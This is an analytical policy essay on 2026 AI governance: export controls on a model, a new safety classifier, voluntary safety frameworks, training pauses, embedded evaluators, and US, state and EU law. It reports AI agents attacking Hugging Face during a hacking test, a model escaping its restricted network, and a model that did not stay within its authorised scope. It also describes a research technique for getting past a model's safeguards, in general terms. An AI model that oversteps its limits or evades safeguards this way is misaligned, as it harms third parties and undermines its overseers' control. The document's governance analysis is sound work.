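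Officials could still reasonably have worried that a technique for getting Fable 5 to find easy flaws might also get it to find flaws that only it can find. Repeating the easy results with weaker models doesn't rule this out. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to its strongest models, but it was defending its own product, and the government gave no detailed public explanation to compare with the company's.

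The best outside evidence comes from Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, with whom Anthropic shared the Amazon report. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". The security experts' open letter against the controls followed. Moussouris's account supports Anthropic's description of the requests as defensive, but she couldn't learn from the report what else the same technique might unlock.

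### The filter that brought it back

For about two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour the researchers had described. On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of vetted American organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5, the heavily guarded public version, on June 30, and users around the world regained access the next day.

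Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker who keeps trying may eventually get past it, but the company says the model may then give some information, though not in enough detail to help a cyberattacker. The 99% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how Anthropic counted cases, because an attacker can reword a request in many ways.

Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, tells customers that Fable 5 refuses requests at "materially higher" rates than earlier Claude models and that their software should treat a refusal as an ordinary result. Customers don't pay for a request that the classifier blocks at the outset, but if it stops an answer partway, they pay for the part already written. AWS's statement doesn't show how much of the increase in refusals comes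 from the June classifier and how much from the wide safety margin at launch.

CAISI reportedly praised both the old and the new safeguards. If its researchers already thought the old ones extraordinarily strong before June 12, it is hard to see why the government acted. They may have tested the old safeguards only after that date, or officials elsewhere in government may have overruled them or worried about something else.

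Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, confirmed part of this account. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he gave no test results. The results on weaker models, the 99% figure and CAISI's verdict therefore rest on Anthropic's account.

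Beyond Fable 5, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for their research. It had already been helping the government develop the approach in Trump's executive order of June 2. The promises were voluntary, but Anthropic published them on the day the government lifted the controls, when the company had a strong reason to please officials.

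### What the government could compel

The table compares the two disputes on the points that matter most for how easily politics can change a safeguard.

| | Usage policy | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What officials wanted | Fewer restrictions on military use | Tighter control of a powerful model |
| Who lost access | Federal agencies and defence contractors | Every user |
| What changed in the safeguards | Anthropic kept both restrictions | Anthropic added a stricter filter for all Fable 5 users |
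| Explanation at the time | A formal notice, with the supporting memo withheld until Anthropic sued | A letter without specific details, according to Anthropic |
| Court rulings | Two, which conflict | None before the controls ended |
| Time to resolve | Still open in late November | 18 days |

The government did not formally order Anthropic to rewrite a safeguard in either dispute. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force a rewrite but never did, so no court decided whether the law would have allowed it. The export order restricted who could use the models and didn't require any particular filter. The government's power came from making it expensive for Anthropic to keep its safeguards unchanged.

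While it lasted, the June export order probably cost Anthropic much more money than the designation did. Anthropic lost the Pentagon and a good deal of related business because of the designation, but it could still sell to everyone else. The export order took its best public model away from all its customers within days of launch.

That difference may explain why Anthropic changed its classifier but not its usage policy, but the government's two demands were also very different. Anthropic had told the court that giving up its remaining limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A stricter filter only required it to do more of what it already believed in, though it would annoy some programmers. The two cases therefore can't show whether Anthropic would have kept its restrictions under pressure as heavy as June's.

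Ordinary bargaining loosened the usage policy more than any threat did. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its military restrictions while negotiating over GenAI.mil, before Hegseth threatened anything, and the government gained no further concessions from the designation. Concessions made in bargaining attract little attention, and the details of this one became public largely because the talks failed and a judge required the government to produce its records.

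Anthropic kept its two restrictions in its policy, but they no longer limited most of what the Pentagon did with AI because it could use other suppliers. Michael said in November that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities".

The courts gave Anthropic more protection in the dispute over the usage policy, but the company still waited 17 days after suing for Lin to issue a preliminary injunction. The June controls lasted only one day longer. A developer facing a similar order would have to choose between leaving its model offline while a judge considered the case and changing the safeguard to bring it back online. If it changed the safeguard, a later victory in court would come too late to affect that decision.

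The Fable 5 dispute ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful or a public explanation of how serious a bypass must be to justify such an order. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all leading developers, with a lasting and transparent process for government involvement in releases.

A developer can also reverse a change like the June filter without approval from a court or Congress. By September, Anthropic was letting Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, which was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. That part of the restriction had lasted about two months.

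## Whether companies keep voluntary safety commitments

A developer can freely rewrite its promises about safeguards, the broadest of which are in its frontier safety framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the strictest promise in its framework. But later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training at some disadvantage to themselves, so companies don't always abandon safety when it conflicts with their other interests.

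### What a framework promises and who can change it

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company must have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model that reaches the High level in a dangerous field before deploying it. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

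Nobody outside OpenAI has a vote in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, and the framework's key terms are open to interpretation. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work. Two managers could disagree about whether the same red-teaming results showed a sufficiently small risk, and both be following the framework.

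Some laws now require large developers to publish such plans. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with those laws, and it expects to keep updating that document too.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards for more capable models. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the policy text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund also describe the policy as containing a commitment to pause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

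Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) said that telling when a model had crossed a threshold was much harder than expected. Claude passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which described the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

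The difficulty of testing is a weak reason to drop a promise to pause, since an unclear result can equally justify more caution. Anthropic itself had added safeguards when results were unclear. A stronger reason is that a company that promises to pause until it meets an impossible condition would have to stop for good while its rivals continue.

The mention of politics shows that a change of priorities in Washington can weaken a commitment without an order or a threat. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The new version took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline over military use, but Anthropic didn't mention that dispute in its explanation, and it refused to change its usage policy that week.

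Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over competitors. It also publishes what it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" safety goals and grades its own progress on them. One goal is a red-teaming method that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do together. Every three to six months, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models and how well its safeguards address them. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances, which didn't yet apply to Anthropic's models in February.

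Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0.

### Broken or rewritten

A company breaks a commitment if it acts against a rule still in force, and rewrites one if it changes the rule first and tells people. By that test, Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause, because it published the new version with its reasons before reaching the levels it thought it couldn't manage. It had also always said it would revise the policy.

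Many critics don't accept the distinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to be released. If employees described the policy that way, the critic's complaint is fair, because a promise that the company can cancel when it becomes inconvenient doesn't bind it.

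Rewriting the policy had little visible effect on misuse safeguards. Anthropic kept its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, which it says the earlier policy pushed it to develop. Less than four months after dropping its commitment to pause, it launched Fable 5 with its widest safety margin yet. The new policy no longer publicly commits the company to stop if future safeguards aren't ready, though nobody can know whether it would have honoured that commitment.

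### Promises that depend on rivals

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

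These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to back away from its commitment quietly, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. A rival that could justify using the exception arguably existed by July 2026, when FAR.AI found that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 took few resources. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the exception, and it tightened its safeguards that summer.

Other companies have made their plans depend on rivals in less obvious ways. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework based its threshold on whether a model would *uniquely* enable an attack, so a danger could fall below the threshold because of a rival's careless release. Meta's test has the same flaw as a jailbreak scale that counts other companies' models.

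*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was also revising its framework. The new version might keep the exception, narrow it or drop it.

### What companies held back in 2026

The breach in that title happened in July. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over the following months, OpenAI stopped work three times and Anthropic delayed a new model.

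| Announced or reported | What the company held back | Duration | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Until August 28 | To strengthen safeguards |
| September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
| September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
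| November | Pre-training of Anthropic's next model, the first and most expensive stage | At least six weeks | To strengthen safeguards, with no incident behind it |

These decisions were mainly about the danger of models acting on their own rather than people misusing them, but they still test whether a company will give up time and money for safety without a legal order.

Incidents best explain what OpenAI did. The company links its stricter rules to the Hugging Face attack, and the September pause followed a model's escape from its restricted network on September 20, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In August, the framework probably mattered too. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on August 7 that the company couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which would require safeguards during development.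 eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused its largest planned run while it strengthened those safeguards. This is about the clearest case of a company following its framework, although the attack would have been a good reason to pause even without one.

OpenAI also accepted continuing burdens on its work. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed. Since the summer, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access, and it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

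According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that suspending training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did so without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants common standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by outside pressure. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported it on November 30, 11 days after the company went public. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will lose less than six weeks of progress. The announcement appeared in an essay calling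 for new laws, and a voluntary sacrifice makes such a call more persuasive.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. Customers could see that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't arrive in October, but the reason came from internal tests. OpenAI itself reported the length of the September pause. To help create a common measure of progress, OpenAI published data on how well its successive models predict text, but InfoCom notes that the figures come from internal code and outsiders can't check them.

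The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's safety cases. On September 28, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them "an aspirational north star" and said the company was still working on a framework for them. By November 18, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes OpenAI had introduced and said the company's new requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI may have made real progress in those seven weeks, but outsiders would need to see a finished safety case to judge how demanding it is.

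### The White House Accord

On September 29, the US government put its name to a set of voluntary promises. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and tries to stop them from getting into systems they shouldn't.
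- An internal team checks that these controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings.

The first layer could cover misuse safeguards, but the accord doesn't set a detection rate, a minimum number of red-teaming hours or a testing method, and it doesn't appoint a common auditor. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will largely decide what their own promises mean.

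*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the government can't enforce the accord because it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A president could still pressure a company that ignored the accord, since the administration had already shown in the Fable 5 dispute how much it could do without a specific safety law. But that pressure would depend on the president's priorities at the time, whereas a lasting commitment is supposed to hold even when those priorities change.

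### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, Amodei had made a stricter proposal, that every leading developer admit embedded evaluators. These are outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's and check whether it keeps its commitments. He committed Anthropic to this at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day. Both pledges came before the accord, so the government can't have caused them by itself. Altman's quick reply is some evidence for what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice pushes others to match it.

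On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction.

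OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. One is Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with limited access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. Apollo won the right to explain these limits publicly, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't examine.

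Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. The accord is easier to fulfill because it asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI calls this a first phase and may still do what Altman promised, but so far it hasn't fully kept the pledge or openly revised it.

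ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* claims that OpenAI admits political pressure forced it to act. That goes further than OpenAI's own statement, which says only that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI was under pressure, though. California sued it the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

Some critics doubt that even Anthropic's arrangement can work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, that its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. The October terms partly answer this by protecting METR's right to publish, and people would notice if Anthropic withdrew access after an unwelcome finding. But METR can only check and report. It can't stop a release the way a bank regulator can stop a bank.

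Outside researchers also have limited time. Mother Jones reports that after the Hugging Face attack, outside researchers got two days at OpenAI and later returned, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's. A permanent team would probably analyze such material better.

Most of the embedded work also concerns whether models obey their developers, not whether classifiers stop human attackers. The closest thing to a check on misuse safeguards is SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and needs the company's approval to publish.

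### When a promise becomes expensive

Sceptics say that companies keep voluntary promises only until they become costly. A simple model shows what evaluators can change about this. Let c be the cost of keeping a promise, L the loss if outsiders catch the company secretly breaking it, and p the chance that they do. A company that cares only about money will prefer secretly breaking the promise to keeping it if

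p × L < c.

Evaluators make it riskier for a company to break a safety commitment secretly, but they don't make it more expensive to rewrite the commitment openly. Suppose keeping a commitment would cost a company $500 million, and getting caught breaking it would cost $2 billion. With a 10% chance of getting caught, breaking it costs $200 million on average, so the company breaks it. If evaluators raise the chance to 50%, the average cost rises to $1 billion, and keeping the commitment becomes cheaper than breaking it. But if the company can openly rewrite the commitment and lose only $100 million to bad publicity, rewriting is the cheapest choice in both cases.

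What happened in 2026 fits this fairly well. Anthropic's promise to pause could have stopped its most important work indefinitely, and the company rewrote the promise before that happened. Keeping Altman's pledge in full would have exposed many of OpenAI's secrets, and the company has so far delivered a version that exposes fewer. Anthropic gave METR much of what it had promised but withheld its most valuable technical information.

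The pauses show that companies sometimes make real sacrifices, so the sceptics' claim is too strong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does, but not always. However, the companies chose when most of these pauses would end. An 11-day halt or a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than a promise to wait for as long as the safeguards take, and neither company has yet stopped for long while a rival pulled ahead.

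Both companies now say that voluntary promises aren't enough. OpenAI said in September that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements, and in November Amodei argued that only a law could make sure companies complied widely.

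## Whether laws last longer than executive policy

A law binds companies that don't volunteer, and it should also be harder to undo than a president's order, which matters if safeguards have to survive changes of government. Since 2023, US presidents have made federal AI policy mostly by order, while several states have passed laws on the most advanced models. Congress has spent much of that time arguing over whether to override the state laws and what to replace them with.

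### An order that lasted 15 months

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. It covered models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by automating powerful cyberattacks, even if their developers had added safeguards against those uses. Companies developing these models had to give the government their red-teaming results and describe what they had done to reduce the dangers. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for one trained mainly on biological sequences.

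The reporting rule didn't set a standard for how well safeguards had to work. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, an emergency law that the administration used to learn about safeguards. In February 2026, under the next administration, Hegseth threatened to use the same law to remove restrictions set by Anthropic. A statute can stay in force through several presidencies and still let each president pursue a different policy.

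Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He confirmed this in a letter to Congress, printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The order had lasted less than 15 months, and Trump didn't need anyone's consent to end it.

### New names for the testing bodies

The US government's AI testing body survived the change of president. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries. He also told it to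 oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

The change affected misuse safeguards less than Lutnick's language suggests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that voluntary testing of models before release began under Biden. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission. Testing for weapons and hacking probably survived because both administrations cared about those dangers. The body has since changed its name again, to one that includes "Super Intelligence".

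Britain made a similar change in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to focus on crime and national security and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. No statute established the institute or its US counterpart, so a British minister or US commerce secretary could narrow their work again without the legislature's approval.

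### One administration changes its mind

Trump spent 2025 removing rules on AI, but his policy changed direction in the spring of 2026, without an election. In early May, after Anthropic's previews of Mythos raised fears about hacking, officials were considering requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain models. The National Law Review reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

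By late May the White House had drafted a much milder order and invited AI executives to the signing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the event fell through after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, campaigned against the order overnight. Trump said he didn't want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China. On June 2 he signed a nearly identical order. The draft had let developers give the government access up to 90 days before other trusted partners, and the final version reduced this to 30.

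That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency use a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to let the government examine these models early and help pick their first outside users. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

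The benchmark measures what a model can do, not whether its safeguards hold. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order gives no specifics on safety testing. Observers disagreed about which way policy had moved. Insurance Journal called the approach hands-off, while Shein (2026), in *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*, called it a notable shift away from a hands-off posture. Both descriptions are fair, since Trump asked for more in the order than he had in 2025, but much less than his officials had been discussing a month earlier.

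Ten days later, the government imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 offline. Within about six weeks, it had considered compulsory clearance, rejected it in writing, and then used a different power to force a released model off the market. By the end of September, it was relying on the voluntary White House Accord. A company designing safeguards in April for an autumn release couldn't have known what the government would want by then.

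### Pressing states to drop their laws

States can pass AI laws without the president's approval. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* explains that only Congress can override them. Trump's order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), therefore created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the most "onerous" laws within 90 days and make states with those laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

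The order's examples of bad laws mostly concern discrimination and what Trump calls ideological bias. But it also targets laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that would violate their free speech rights, and state frontier laws mainly require disclosure.

Officials were slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but in May the National Law Review found that the Commerce Department's list and two related projects had stalled. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

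Legal pressure can help change a law even without a court ruling. Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the suit. Before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 with one that EPIC says drops many safety and testing requirements. The suit may not have been the only reason for the change, and the law wasn't about misuse safeguards.

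In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. In a February 12 letter, the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill then died in the Senate. Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back in the coming session. A White House letter may be enough to stop a state bill, but it can't repeal a law that has already passed.

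### What three states require

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they use recognised standards and best practices and how they reduce the risks they find. They must follow this framework and give the state a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law therefore gives frontier safety frameworks some legal force in California. A company that secretly leaves out a safeguard promised in its framework breaks the law, but it can still change the promise.

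New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It too requires large developers to publish their safety and security protocols, and they must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as a frontier model safety bill.

A state legislature and governor can repeal any of these laws. Congress could also override all three at once, and its members have been trying to do something similar since 2025.

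### Failed attempts at preemption

Republicans first tried to block state AI laws by putting a ten-year moratorium in the summer 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again in December with the annual defence bill, but House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded defeat. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both failures to the lack of a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws, which left the campaign open to attack from the populist right, the left and child-safety groups at once.

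Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed such a standard in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), their draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build models and required the largest developers to undergo an independent audit every six months. It would also have established CAISI in law, making it much harder for a commerce secretary to abolish. But the audits, transparency duties and limits on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, so they could have ended sooner than a popular executive order.

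Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, contains the safety rules. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the original bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

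On November 19, Trahan released a new outline with what she calls floor preemption, which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one. If the federal law gave developers a week to report an incident, for example, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand, whereas the July version would have overridden it. It's less clear what would happen to a state law that was stricter than the federal one on reporting but looser on audits, or who would decide whether it was more protective overall.

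Industry groups object that a floor leaves companies with the patchwork of rules they already have. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, says inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. His group's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is weak evidence about frontier laws in particular, which apply to only a handful of very large companies.

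### Emergency powers with limits

The FRONTIER Act would also regulate the kind of intervention that took Fable 5 offline. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the government would have to justify it at an expedited hearing.

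In June, by contrast, Anthropic received a letter that it says gave no specific details. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But a government that wanted to avoid the hearing could give another reason for the restriction, such as controlling exports. Even an order that stayed within the bill's limits could be disruptive, since a provisional order could last 45 days, much longer than the 18 days for which Anthropic lost its model in June.

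### What the midterms change

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They can now set the agenda in both chambers, but they are four votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least 11 Republican senators.

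A bill that weakened state laws would be even harder to pass, because Democrats generally want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. According to the National Law Review, Congress is now far less likely to preempt state laws, and those laws will probably keep setting the standard that companies follow. Its analysis also suggests that AI measures have a better chance as part of a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the defence budget. The election also strengthened the states' position. Lau and colleagues count 30 Democratic governors, the party's first majority since 2011, and six more states under full Democratic control.

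The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Politico reported in November that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. That would make the bill less appealing to Republicans, whose votes it needs in the Senate. The bill will also compete with other proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals ranging from a compulsory shutdown switch to a ban on releasing superintelligent AI.

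*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers, Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, disagreed about preemption at a debate in Washington on December 1, but none of them predicted a comprehensive law within a year. Fiefia and Butler doubted that one would pass, while Schruers expected some movement but questioned how far it would go. Public opinion might change this, since 66% of registered voters in an October survey wanted more AI regulation. The National Law Review suggests that a poor election result could make Republicans reconsider.

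Once a law had passed, the veto and the 60-vote rule would help protect it, because its opponents would need the same votes to repeal it. A president could still neglect to enforce it. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But an official appointed by the commerce secretary would write the detailed rules and license the outside verifiers, so a hostile administration could weaken the law considerably without changing its text.

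### Europe postpones one set of duties and keeps another

The European Union already has a statute that covers frontier models. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them adversarially, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

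The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply on the same day. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. They will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree to the delay, which made it much harder than revoking an executive order, but they did so before the rules had applied to anyone.

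The Omnibus kept the duties that matter most for misuse safeguards, which are those on general-purpose models. A developer that weakened its classifiers for every customer to suit the US government could therefore face action from EU regulators, unless it kept a stricter version for Europe.

### Whether a safeguard has to work

Most of these laws regulate what a developer writes in its plan and whether it follows that plan. Under California's law, a company that follows a modest plan is in a better legal position than one that sometimes fails to follow an ambitious plan. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend a modest plan. In the spring of 2026, GAO investigators got dangerous help from four leading chatbots. A developer could have such a failure while following its published framework.

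The European duty to mitigate systemic risks goes further because developers can't meet it just by publishing a plan. But the AI Act doesn't specify a detection rate or how many hours a safeguard must withstand expert attack, so the Commission will have to judge case by case whether a developer has done enough. It has been able to penalise developers only since August.

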